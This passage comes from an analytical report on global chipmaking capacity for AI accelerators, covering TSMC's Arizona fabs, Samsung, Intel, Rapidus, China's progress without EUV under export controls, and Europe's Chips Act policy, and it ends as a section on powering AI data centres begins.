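Some of Apple's chips are smaller than that, which would lower the count, but wafers for other customers would raise it. At 14,000 wafers a month, the Arizona fab could produce the main B200 dies for a gigawatt campus in about seven weeks.

TSMC's Arizona site could not produce finished accelerators. TrendForce reported that its first chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD went to Taiwan for advanced packaging. In July 2026 Wei said a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. The packaging company Amkor is building another nearby and plans to start production in 2028. Until one of these plants is running, a blockade of Taiwan would stop production of American AI chips almost as completely as it would have in 2020.

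TSMC's Arizona fabs also lag four to five years behind those in Taiwan in technology. TSMC started 5 nm production in Taiwan in 2020, 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. The corresponding dates in Arizona are late 2024, the third quarter of 2027 and "by the end of the decade". The lag is partly a result of policy, as Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that they wanted to keep overseas fabs two generations behind those on the island.

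The cost premium is modest. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Analysts quoted by TrendForce expected that prices at the American fabs could rise by more than 10%. Wei has since confirmed that TSMC's prices depend on where it makes a wafer, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). The premium hardly matters for AI chips. The dies make up about a seventh of the B200's production cost, so a 20% premium on them adds less than 3% to the total.

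The difference affects TSMC itself more. It expects new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, according to 张. Its quarterly results and forecasts imply sales of about $176 billion for the year, so the reduction amounts to roughly $3.5 billion across all its overseas sites. The company expects the reduction to grow to 3 or 4 points as more American fabs start up. The Arizona subsidiary's profits fell by 99% in a single quarter of 2025, to about $1.3 million, and Taiwan News links the pressure on earnings to preparations for the second fab. By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits again, according to Chen.

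The plan has grown to $265 billion, and Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*, counts 12 fabrication and packaging plants in it. By December 2026 the fabs had reached these stages:

- The first is making 4 nm chips in volume.
- The second, for 3 nm, is installing machines. TSMC moved its start forward from 2028 because American customers pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).
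- The third, for 2 nm and its successor A16, has been under construction since April 2025 and should receive machines in September 2027.
- The fourth was at the stage of site preparation in July.
- The fifth broke ground on 4 December, with no production date.

Customers have reportedly booked all the capacity of the first four Arizona fabs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). The completed site should hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Wei has declined to give a schedule, saying it will depend on the market.

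TSMC needed about two years to get from the first machine to volume production at its first Arizona fab. Now that it has trained staff and working suppliers nearby, it plans to take less than one year at the second. A company may therefore face most of the delay in a new region only once, provided that it keeps building there.

### Samsung and Intel in the United States

Samsung had run a fab in Austin for more than two decades when it announced another in nearby Taylor, Texas, in November 2021. It expected to spend $17 billion and start production in the second half of 2024. The start slipped to 2026 at the earliest, mainly because Samsung lacked customers for the plant and saw little reason to install equipment without them. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract, running to 2033, for AI chips from Taylor. By then Samsung had decided to make 2 nm chips there instead of the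 4 nm chips it first planned. Samsung already had the experience, the money, a promised federal grant of $4.7 billion and a mostly finished building, but Tesla's order did more to advance the schedule than any of these.

Intel, which has made chips in Arizona since 1980, announced two new fabs there in March 2021 and declared the first, Fab 52, operational in October 2025. That took four years and seven months, nearly the same time as TSMC took as a newcomer to the state. The comparison is rough because Intel was also developing the fab's manufacturing process, 18A, and was short of money. Still, it suggests that much of the delay comes from building in the United States rather than from TSMC's unfamiliarity with the country.

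Intel was making chips in volume, but its yields were still low. Its finance chief told investors in October 2025 that 18A yields were high enough to supply Intel's own products but too low for an adequate profit, and that they would probably not reach an acceptable industry level until 2027. Intel has also slowed its largest project, in Ohio. When it announced the site in January 2022, it planned to start production in 2025, but it now expects to start in 2030 or 2031.

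### Rapidus: straight to 2 nm

Japan led the world in chips in the 1980s, but its logic chipmakers stopped advancing at around 40 nm. Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in August 2022 with government backing. It aims to go directly to 2 nm, skipping more generations than anyone else has tried to skip.

Rapidus bought the underlying technology from IBM, which supplies know-how but does no manufacturing itself, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026). Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, to learn the process. It broke ground in Chitose, on Hokkaido, in September 2023 and installed its first EUV machine 15 months later. The pilot line has been running since April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Construction was faster than any of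 TSMC's in Arizona.

In July 2025 Rapidus showed working gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate that switches the current wraps completely around the channel. In November 2026, however, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) relayed reports that the company had not yet produced working static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside every processor. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, which must match one another closely. Chipmakers use large blocks of these cells to test a new process because each cell has a known address, so engineers can locate the fault when one fails.

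TSMC's progress on A14 suggests how far behind Rapidus is. In July 2026, about two years before volume production, TSMC was getting a yield of close to 90% on test chips with 256 megabits of SRAM, which have about 1.6 billion transistors in their memory cells alone. Rapidus has promised volume production between October 2027 and March 2028, but a year before that period it reportedly had no working cells. Its spokesperson told EconoTimes that the target stands and that research details are confidential. A company can solve such a problem suddenly, since one wrong step in the process may spoil every cell, but it must then still raise its yield, which takes a long time.

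On 3 December 2026 Nikkei reported that Rapidus would delay its AI chips until fiscal 2028, which starts in April 2028, or beyond. According to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), the company had planned to release two process design kits, which give designers the foundry's rules and measurements. The simpler kit is for chips in cars and robots. The more complex kit, for data-centre chips, is late, which the company attributes to growing demands from customers. Even without further delays, Rapidus will have taken at least five years and eight months from its founding to make AI chips in volume.

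Rapidus also has to find buyers. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers in July 2026, none of which had committed to large orders. Rapidus hopes to attract them with speed. It processes each wafer individually instead of in batches and aims to finish one in about 50 days. That would also give its engineers around seven attempts a year to improve the process, compared with two at a fab with a six-month cycle. The idea is sensible, but the speed is of little use until the chips work, and individual processing uses machines less efficiently.

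Japan's support for Rapidus is large for a public subsidy. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) puts it at 2.6 trillion yen, or about $16.5 billion, including 150 billion yen added in June 2026. Rapidus says it needs around 5 trillion yen to reach volume production, so the state has covered roughly half. The company's share capital, which includes some of that public money, has reached 425 billion yen, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, so four years of Japanese support equal about three months of TSMC's planned investment.

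### What the export controls block

China is trying to reach the leading edge despite foreign export controls. It has never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from delivering one in 2019. The United States imposed broader controls in October 2022. It required licences for selling the strongest AI chips to China, restricted exports of the machines needed to make advanced logic and memory chips, and barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs make such chips.

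Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines during 2023. The Dutch rules covered the more advanced immersion DUV machines, but Chinese companies bought large numbers of these before the rules took effect and still use them. In October 2023 the United States closed a gap in its export controls that Nvidia had used to sell slightly slower versions of its chips to China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking machines.

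The United States has since both tightened and loosened its rules on finished chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it made it possible to obtain licences for the much stronger H200. It also dropped its licence requirement for chip design software within two months of introducing it. The controls on EUV machines have remained steady. They are also the hardest for China to evade, since smugglers can carry accelerators in a suitcase, while an EUV machine fills several aircraft and needs constant service from its maker.

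### SMIC and Huawei without EUV

In August 2023, American officials were surprised to learn that a new Huawei phone contained a 7 nm processor. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, had made it with DUV machines and multiple patterning. In late 2025, analysts at TechInsights found that another Huawei phone contained a chip made with a more advanced SMIC process, close to 5 nm though less dense than those of TSMC and Samsung. China has therefore gone beyond the node where most engineers expected DUV to stop making commercial sense, about five years after TSMC passed it.

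The method's main drawback is low yield. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's Ascend AI dies worked, twice the share of a year earlier. For dies of about 665 mm², the Poisson formula converts a 40% yield to 0.14 defects per cm², roughly double the rate assumed for TSMC. On the same line, 87% of 1 cm² phone processors would work, which helps to explain why Huawei could sell phones in quantity long before it could supply many accelerators.

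Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these dies and does roughly a third as much arithmetic as a B200. A wafer holds about 77 dies, so SMIC gets:

77 × 0.40 ÷ 2 ≈ 15 accelerators per wafer, worth about 5 B200s

TSMC gets about 19 B200s from a wafer before packaging losses. An SMIC wafer thus provides a little over a quarter as much computing power as a TSMC wafer, and it takes more machine time to make. Chinese yields may have improved since the 2025 report, but Chinese fabs publish almost no data that would confirm this.

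Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. At three 910Cs to one B200, that equals around 200,000 B200s, fewer than the 341,000 in a single gigawatt campus. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. McGuire favours strict export controls, and his estimate doesn't cover the other Chinese companies that make accelerators. But the Chinese total would have to be several times higher than his estimate to alter the conclusion that China is far behind.

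Huawei's past accelerator shipments also overstate what SMIC can produce, because some of the chips sold as Chinese contain dies made by Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei obtained more than two million of these Ascend dies through intermediaries, without TSMC knowing who the real customer was.

Memory may be a tighter limit than dies. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Huawei stockpiled foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls, and the Chinese company best placed to replace them is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's main maker of ordinary memory chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT might make two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 units of the 910C. Huawei has announced HBM of its own design, but a Chinese manufacturer still has to produce it in volume. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron cannot meet demand even though they have unrestricted access to machines,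 so China's shortage is unlikely to end quickly.

### Chinese lithography machines

James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China has made good progress with the machines that deposit and etch films. Lithography lags far behind, and James puts the production target for Chinese DUV machines at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. Still, Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has started producing immersion DUV machines and is moving towards limited commercial use.

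Five machines could matter more than the comparison with ASML suggests. Suppose that each exposes 150 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's best, and runs 70% of the time, and that a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures:

5 × 150 × 8,760 × 0.70 ÷ 50 ≈ 92,000 wafers a year

That would be a useful addition to SMIC's capacity every year. Nobody outside China knows whether the machines come close to this performance, and in particular whether they can align successive exposures accurately enough for multiple patterning. A machine that works well for 28 nm chips with a single exposure may be useless for 7 nm chips.

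China's work on EUV is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produces EUV light. The government reportedly wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to James, it had made no chips as of August 2026.

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, began showing a second effort in October 2026, with an EUV light source at an industrial fair. Scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the company in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company says that the source produces just over 15 watts, that 90% of its parts are Chinese, and that it has run continuously for more than 100 hours. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026)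 notes that ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. A scanner's speed depends closely on the power of its light, so 15 watts would allow about 6% of the speed of ASML's first production machines. Langdao drives its source with a 1,000-watt laser. At the same efficiency, 250 watts would require a laser of nearly 17,000 watts and a way to keep the mirrors clean at that power. The source would also have to run far longer than 100 hours, because a fab operates all year.

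The claim that the technology will be ready in three to five years came from staff at the exhibition and covered only mass production of the light source, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. The two forecasts are compatible, because a complete machine also needs the mirrors, the moving stage and the software to keep everything aligned.

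Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that the controls are pointless. He recalls the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine, and says he has yet to hear of it entering mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. The DUV programme was late, but China is now producing immersion DUV machines, which weakens Ahn's example.

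ASML took 12 years to get from a prototype to a high-volume machine. As a rough guide, the same pace would take China from the Shenzhen prototype, completed in early 2025, to a high-volume machine in 2037. China should be faster than that, because it knows that the method works, has hired people who built the original and faces no commercial limit on spending. But ASML could buy the world's best lasers and mirrors, while China has to develop its own. A machine that prints some chips seems possible in the early 2030s, and one that a fab would choose to run in volume seems more likely in the mid-2030s.

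### What money, state pressure and an experienced partner changed

Money bought buildings and machines in every country where export controls allowed it. Rapidus had a pilot line 19 months after breaking ground. Money helped much less with later stages, and Samsung's case suggests that it cannot even keep construction on schedule when nobody has ordered the chips. China's third state chip fund, set up in 2024, has $47 billion, nearly three times Japan's support for Rapidus, but it has not overcome China's lack of EUV machines.

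State pressure mainly decided where companies built. TSMC had little commercial reason to build in Arizona, but it did so and kept expanding under a mix of grants, tax credits and threatened tariffs. Its direct grant of $6.6 billion is only 2.5% of the currently planned investment, so the tariffs and the wishes of its American customers probably mattered more. In China, US export controls unintentionally gave SMIC a large customer with no alternative supplier, which Samsung lacked in Texas and Rapidus still lacks. Huawei keeps buying despite yields that would drive away any company with a choice, and SMIC learns from making those chips.

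An experienced manufacturing partner made the largest difference to yield. TSMC moved a finished process and the people who ran it to Arizona, where the fab matched Taiwan's yields from the start of volume production. IBM could teach Rapidus how to make a 2 nm transistor, but it could not teach high-volume production because it had no high-volume fab of its own. Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is planning in the United States, may offer another test. Musk has enormous resources, yet 张 reports that by October 2026 his project was in talks with TSMC about working together. Wei said that various arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the plant.

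The table below lists the dates and costs of each attempt. The Chinese projects had no public launch, so the second column gives their first known result instead.

| Attempt | Announced | Volume production | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | May 2020 | late 2024 | $12 billion at first; $265 billion for the whole site | packaging in Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | December 2022 | third quarter of 2027, expected | part of the $265 billion | machines and qualification; packaging |
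| Samsung, Taylor (2 nm) | November 2021 | planned for 2024, then 2026 or later | $17 billion at first | customers beyond Tesla; yield |
| Intel, Arizona Fab 52 (18A) | March 2021 | late 2025 | $20 billion at first, for two fabs | outside customers; yield |
| Rapidus (2 nm) | August 2022 | October 2027 to March 2028, at risk; AI chips from April 2028 or later | about $32 billion | working SRAM; yield; a volume customer |
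| SMIC (7 nm and near 5 nm, with DUV) | phone chip in August 2023 | 2023 for phones, later for accelerators | undisclosed | EUV; yield; HBM |
| Chinese EUV machine | prototype in early 2025 | 2028–2030 on reported Chinese hopes; after 2036 according to sceptics | undisclosed | light power, optics, reliability |

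## Europe's position in chips

TSMC in Arizona, Rapidus in Hokkaido and SMIC in China all depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Yet Europe has no full-scale foundry that makes chips below 10 nm for outside customers, and American companies supplied 96% of the AI chips sold there in 2024, according to the European Commission. European companies are strongest at supplying other countries' fabs and at making chips for cars and power supplies.

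The table gives the share of world revenue that companies headquartered in the EU earn at each stage, with a forecast for 2030 under current policies. The market research firm IDC made the estimates for the Commission.

| Stage | Europe's role | 2023 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | leads in lithography, takes part elsewhere | 27.9% | 33.5% |
| Research | leads | – | – |
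| Materials | takes part, leads in a few | 16.8% | 18.7% |
| Chips from companies with their own fabs | leads in power and automotive chips | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Design software | takes part, with American technology | 20.6% | 17.9% |
| Reusable design blocks | almost absent | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Chip design without fabs, including AI chips | almost absent | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Memory | absent | – | – |
| Contract manufacturing | almost absent | 0.9% | 0.5% |
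| Contract packaging and testing | absent | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whole chain | | 11.7% | 11.6% |

### Machines, research, materials and power chips

ASML dominates lithography, but American companies have about 40% of the market for other wafer-processing equipment, Japanese companies 28% and Korean companies 24%, which leaves the EU with less than 10%. But ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, is strong in machines that deposit films one layer of atoms at a time, and Besi, also Dutch, is strong in machines that bond dies together.

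ASML owns just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics for its EUV machines. The light source for these machines comes from San Diego, so ASML could not keep making them for long without American cooperation. Its sales also depend mostly on fabs outside Europe. When the United States or Japan subsidises a fab, part of the money ends up in the Netherlands, which is the main reason the forecast for European equipment makers is so good.

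Europe's other major asset is imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium. Chipmakers from around the world, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, pay to work there on transistors and materials years before they reach volume production. Imec also hosts a pilot line for chips below 2 nm, one of five pilot lines on which the EU and its partners are spending €2.5 billion. But imec, like IBM when it taught Rapidus, is limited by having no high-volume fab. Its research mostly turns into products in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Participants in workshops and interviews for the European Commission's assessment reported that access to the pilot lines was difficult and far too expensive for small companies.

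Among materials suppliers, Merck and Air Liquide lead in deposition chemicals, and Germany's Wacker is a major supplier of the pure silicon for wafers. Europe still imports 75% of the specialty gases its fabs need, and more than half of its supply relies heavily on China. China has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023, and this raised their prices by about 20%. Gallium goes into power and radio chips, which are among Europe's strengths.

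The biggest European chipmakers are Infineon in Germany, the Franco-Italian STMicroelectronics, NXP in the Netherlands and the car supplier Bosch. They make power chips, sensors and microcontrollers, which are small processors that control car brakes or factory motors. Most of these chips need nodes of 40 nm or older. EU companies buy 39% of the world's automotive chips and 23% of its industrial chips, so many of the customers are close by. AI data centres also need power chips to convert the grid's electricity to the low voltage that accelerators use.

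European chip companies earn most of their money from older nodes, and this business is less safe than it used to be. China's share of global chipmaking investment rose from 7% in 2012 to 42% in 2024, and much of China's investment went into the same nodes. If Chinese fabs end up with more capacity than they can fill, European companies will face falling prices for these chips.

### The missing parts of an AI chip industry

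Europe earns a fifth of the world's chip design software revenue through Siemens EDA, whose technology is mostly American. The EU's share of design blocks is 0.3%. That figure excludes Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly every phone, because Arm is British and Japanese-owned.

Europe's AI chip designers are mostly small companies. SiPearl, near Paris, designs central processors for supercomputers, which work alongside accelerators. VSORA, also near Paris, has designed an inference chip for data centres, while Axelera AI in Eindhoven focuses on chips for cameras, robots and other devices. None of the world's 40 largest fabless companies, which design chips but outsource manufacturing, is headquartered in the EU. European engineers began about 1% of the world's new designs at 7 nm or below in 2025, a share forecast to reach 4% in 2030.

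Lack of money is part of the reason. A single 2 nm design can cost up to $1 billion. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), the two branches of the EU's Chips Fund had approved or invested about €416 million in 55 companies by May 2026. Private investors do not make up the difference, since European start-ups in advanced technology raise about a tenth as much as American ones when they need to grow. Some then move abroad or are sold. Japan's SoftBank bought Britain's Graphcore, once Europe's best-known challenger to Nvidia, in 2024.

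Europe has no significant memory production and makes no HBM. None of the 20 largest packaging contractors is from the EU. The first advanced packaging plant in the EU will be in Novara, Italy, and its owner, Silicon Box, is from Singapore.

The EU has one leading-edge fab, in Leixlip, Ireland. It belongs to Intel, and no European company owns a leading-edge fab. The Leixlip fab can process about 35,000 wafers a month on Intel 3, a process one generation behind the newest. Counting wafers alone, three weeks of that output would be enough for the main dies of a gigawatt campus. But Intel uses the capacity for its own processors, and Nvidia's chips are designed for TSMC's process.

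### What "less than 10%" measures

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the bill for a second Chips Act, states that the EU produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors. According to a footnote, this figure is based on the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. It therefore includes chips that Infineon makes in Malaysia and chips that NXP orders from TSMC in Taiwan, but excludes processors that Intel makes in Ireland.

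The footnote describes the whole value chain, from design blocks to packaging, but the European Commission's own estimate for that is 11.7%. The figure better matches Europe's share of world revenue from chips alone, which was 10.1% in 2023 and is expected to fall to 9.6% by 2030.

The EU's share of capacity, which counts the wafers that fabs in the EU can process regardless of who owns them, was 8.1% in 2023. It is close to the revenue figure only by coincidence. It also has a weakness, because it gives a wafer of simple power switches the same weight as a 3 nm wafer that sells for many times as much.

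The choice between capacity and revenue as a measure of Europe's position will matter more as foreign companies expand in Dresden. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has finished the structure of a €1.1 billion expansion there and plans to develop its next generation of low-power chips at the site, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries tops out Dresden expansion* (2026). TSMC is leading a second project in the city. Both projects add capacity in Europe, yet Europe's share of foundry revenue is forecast to fall from 0.9% to 0.5%, presumably because the owners are foreign. Capacity is the more useful measure for assessing Europe's exposure to a blockade of Taiwan, and revenue for assessing who earns the profits.

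### The 2023 Chips Act and its 20% target

The first Chips Act came into force in September 2023. It mainly worked by letting governments subsidise "first-of-a-kind" plants, meaning types of plant the EU did not yet have. Most of the money had to come from national budgets. The EU and its member states planned about €43 billion of public support up to 2030, and the Commission counts €52 billion of public and private money committed to plants so far. The often-quoted €80 billion also includes projects that companies have only announced or planned.

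The goal was for the EU to make 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, about double its share at the time. It will miss this by a wide margin. Capacity in the EU should grow by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030, but the rest of the world is growing just as fast, so the share stays at 8.1%. Reaching 20% of the capacity expected in 2030 would take:

1.39 million ÷ 0.081 × 0.20 ≈ 3.4 million wafers a month

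The planned expansion adds 0.32 million, and the target would have required an extra 2.4 million.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, warned in April 2025 that the target was out of reach. It cited a forecast that Europe's share of revenue along the whole chain would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The newer estimates in the table suggest that Europe had already reached 11.7% in 2023 and will make no further progress. According to Science|Business, Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's microelectronics unit, said in June 2026 that the world market had doubled within a few years and that the Act had at least preserved Europe's share. That is a fair defence of the Act, but the EU still set a target without the money to reach it.

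The worst setback was in Magdeburg, Germany. In March 2022 Intel announced a leading-edge site there, later priced at €30 billion, and the German government promised almost €10 billion, about a third of the cost. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, together with a packaging plant in Poland. Intel was losing money and had too few outside customers to fill its existing fabs. The promised subsidy was not enough to make up for the missing orders, and Samsung had a similar problem in Texas.

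### What Dresden will make

The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) is building a fab that is the largest project under the first Chips Act. TSMC owns 70% of ESMC, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The fab will cost more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying €5 billion, and should eventually process 40,000 wafers a month.

Builders broke ground on ESMC's Dresden fab in August 2024 and celebrated completing the structure on 14 September 2026. ESMC's president said the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). The first machines should arrive in the second half of 2027 (三立新聞網), and production should start at the end of that year (廖, *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產*, 2026). That leaves at most six months between the first machine and the first production. TSMC is allowing 7 to 11 months at its second Arizona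 fab, where it already has trained staff. Older processes are easier to install, but large volumes from Dresden before 2028 seem unlikely. The European Commission expects full operation only in 2028.

The Dresden fab will start at 28 and 22 nm and later add 16 and 12 nm, which TSMC has made in Taiwan since the mid-2010s, so it will not make leading-edge AI chips. A 16 nm chip holds roughly a fifth as many transistors per square millimetre as one from the 5 nm family used for the B200. The fab's output will go mostly into cars and industrial equipment, as its list of shareholders suggests. Europe needs those chips because its supply gets thinner below 40 nm. The project also puts TSMC's engineers and some of its suppliers in Germany, which could make a more advanced fab there quicker to build if TSMC ever agreed to one.

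### Nexperia, and how cheap chips stopped car factories

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked a law on the availability of goods to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The next day, an Amsterdam court imposed separate interim measures on the company. China responded by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's sites in China.

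Nexperia processes wafers in Europe but sends many of them to China for packaging. Chinese restrictions now kept the finished chips from coming back. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within weeks, since they cannot finish a car that lacks even one cheap transistor, and switching to another supplier's part requires new testing. China eased the restrictions in early November, but shortages continued, and Honda announced stoppages at plants in Japan and China that December. By one estimate, Europe lost more than €5 billion of output in the last quarter of 2025.

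A larger European share of wafer capacity would not have prevented this, because the wafers were already made in Europe. Europe lacked the plants to package them. It also lacked information, because the Commission cannot force companies to reveal their stocks or suppliers unless a crisis has been declared. The dispute is a good argument for funding packaging plants, which cost far less than a 2 nm fab but attract much less political interest.

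### The second Chips Act

The Commission presented Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026. The first Act mostly paid for supply, and the new bill tries to create demand as well. Public bodies could pay start-ups to develop prototypes and then buy the best of them, beginning with AI chips for the EU's own computing centres. The aim is €5 billion of such innovation purchases by 2035. Public bodies could also weigh the security of the chip supply alongside price when they buy equipment for essential services.

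The bill would allow a wider range of projects to qualify for national aid. The European Commission wants the "first-of-a-kind" rules to explicitly cover the whole supply chain, including design linked to manufacturing, materials, machines, circuit boards, packaging and assembly. Plants for older chips could qualify if they make supply more secure, a change that is partly a response to Nexperia. The bill would also speed up permits, which take 10 to 18 months in the EU and about six in Taiwan and South Korea.

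The most ambitious plan is for a plant that combines leading-edge chipmaking with 3D packaging, in which dies are stacked. Pilot production could start between 2030 and 2033. The European Commission puts the cost at €20–40 billion, and suggests €15–30 billion for a memory fab and €8–12 billion for leading-edge chip design. Together, the three projects would cost €43–82 billion. *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (Van Gerven, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes for €120 billion of public and private investment in total.

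None of this has a budget yet. The EU's share depends on negotiations over its 2028–2034 spending, and the European Commission admits it would need to increase its chip budget at least tenfold. The European Parliament and the member states must also agree on the bill. In June 2026 Chastanet expected that to take 12 to 18 months, which would mean adoption in the second half of 2027. Frank Bösenberg, head of the industry association Silicon Saxony, told Science|Business that for now the bill was "more a wish list than a real industrial policy".

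### A leading-edge fab, or more of what Europe does well

One argument for building an advanced fab in Europe is that a blockade of Taiwan would cut Europe off from nearly all advanced chips, and its skill in power electronics would not replace them. AI-related parts should also make up more than 70% of the world chip market by 2030, so Europe will keep losing market share if it stays out, however well it makes microcontrollers. A fab might also help European designers by giving them somewhere nearby to test their chips.

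The European Commission has compared two ways of spending €40 billion, of which €15 billion would be public. Spending it all on plants like those Europe already has would add 222,000 wafers a month and €6.6 billion in annual sales. Spending part of it on a leading-edge fab would add only 108,000 wafers a month, 25,000 of them leading-edge, but €11.5 billion in annual sales.

The second figure depends on a generous assumption, which a little arithmetic brings out. The ordinary plants would make 2.66 million wafers a year in the first plan and about 1 million in the second. If an ordinary wafer is worth the same in both:

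€6.6 billion ÷ 2.66 million ≈ €2,500 for each ordinary wafer

€11.5 billion − (1 million × €2,500) ≈ €9 billion from the leading-edge fab

€9 billion ÷ 300,000 ≈ €30,000 for each leading-edge wafer

That is about what TSMC reportedly charges for its 2 nm wafers. The forecast is therefore for a new European fab that runs at full capacity and charges the market leader's price. If the fab sold less than about 46% of its capacity at that price, Europe would earn more from the ordinary plants. This could easily happen, since Intel and Samsung have both had trouble filling leading-edge fabs. The forecast for the ordinary plants is also optimistic, because they would have to compete with a lot of Chinese capacity.

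Amandine Reix, a senior official in the French economy ministry, has doubts about demand for the chips. She said in a panel discussion at the CEA-Leti conference that France wanted proof of real demand in Europe, Science|Business reported. Physical demand should exist. The consultancy Technopolis forecasts that the EU's need for data-centre capacity will grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 61.5 GW in 2036, or about 4.5 GW a year. If all of that growth were for AI, it would require around 104,000 wafers a year at the B200's rate, a third of the fab's output. At Patel's much higher count for Rubin, it would require about nine-tenths of the output. European carmakers might also need 8 million self-driving processors a year by 2030, which would take another quarter of the fab's output if each had a 400 mm² die.

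But Nvidia, Google and the other chip designers choose the foundry, not data-centre owners, and they have designed their chips for TSMC's processes. Public purchases are far too small to change that. The Commission suggests reserving 5% of the planned AI gigafactories, or 25 MW, for European chips. At the B200's power use, that is about 8,500 accelerators, which would need fewer than 600 wafers, less than one day's work for the fab. Such an order could give a start-up badly needed proof that its design works, but a fab needs customers who order every month for years.

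A fab would also leave most of Europe's other dependencies in place. It would use American design software and Japanese photoresist, and its AI chips would need Korean or American HBM. It would cost more to run than its rivals, because European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American or Chinese industry. If the fab began pilot production in 2032, TSMC would already have been making A14 chips for about four years.

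Backing Europe's existing strengths instead is cheaper and less likely to fail. Money for ASML's suppliers, imec's pilot lines and power chips goes to organisations that already have customers. The European Commission worries that weak European demand threatens ASML's position, but it acknowledges that Europe's equipment and materials makers do not depend mainly on European buyers, so they can stay ahead without a nearby fab. However, they cannot supply Europe with accelerators in a crisis, and ASML's importance to TSMC does not guarantee that TSMC could deliver them.

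Europe would do better to fund chip design and packaging first. Chip designers would create the orders a fab needs, and a lack of packaging has already stopped factories. A leading-edge fab makes sense only if TSMC, Samsung or Intel runs it and large customers sign contracts before construction starts. Intel's Leixlip plant should be considered before a new site because it already has the building, EUV machines and trained staff. Europe would have to persuade Intel to use more of the plant for other companies' chips, and would still depend on an American owner, but it could have leading-edge foundry capacity years before a new plant was ready.

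## Supplying a gigawatt of electricity to an AI campus

A country that obtained 341,000 accelerators would still need a power supply for them. Developers can usually build a data centre in one to two years, but the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), reports that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. An earlier IEA analysis suggested that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

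### Why a country with enough electricity can fail to supply one site

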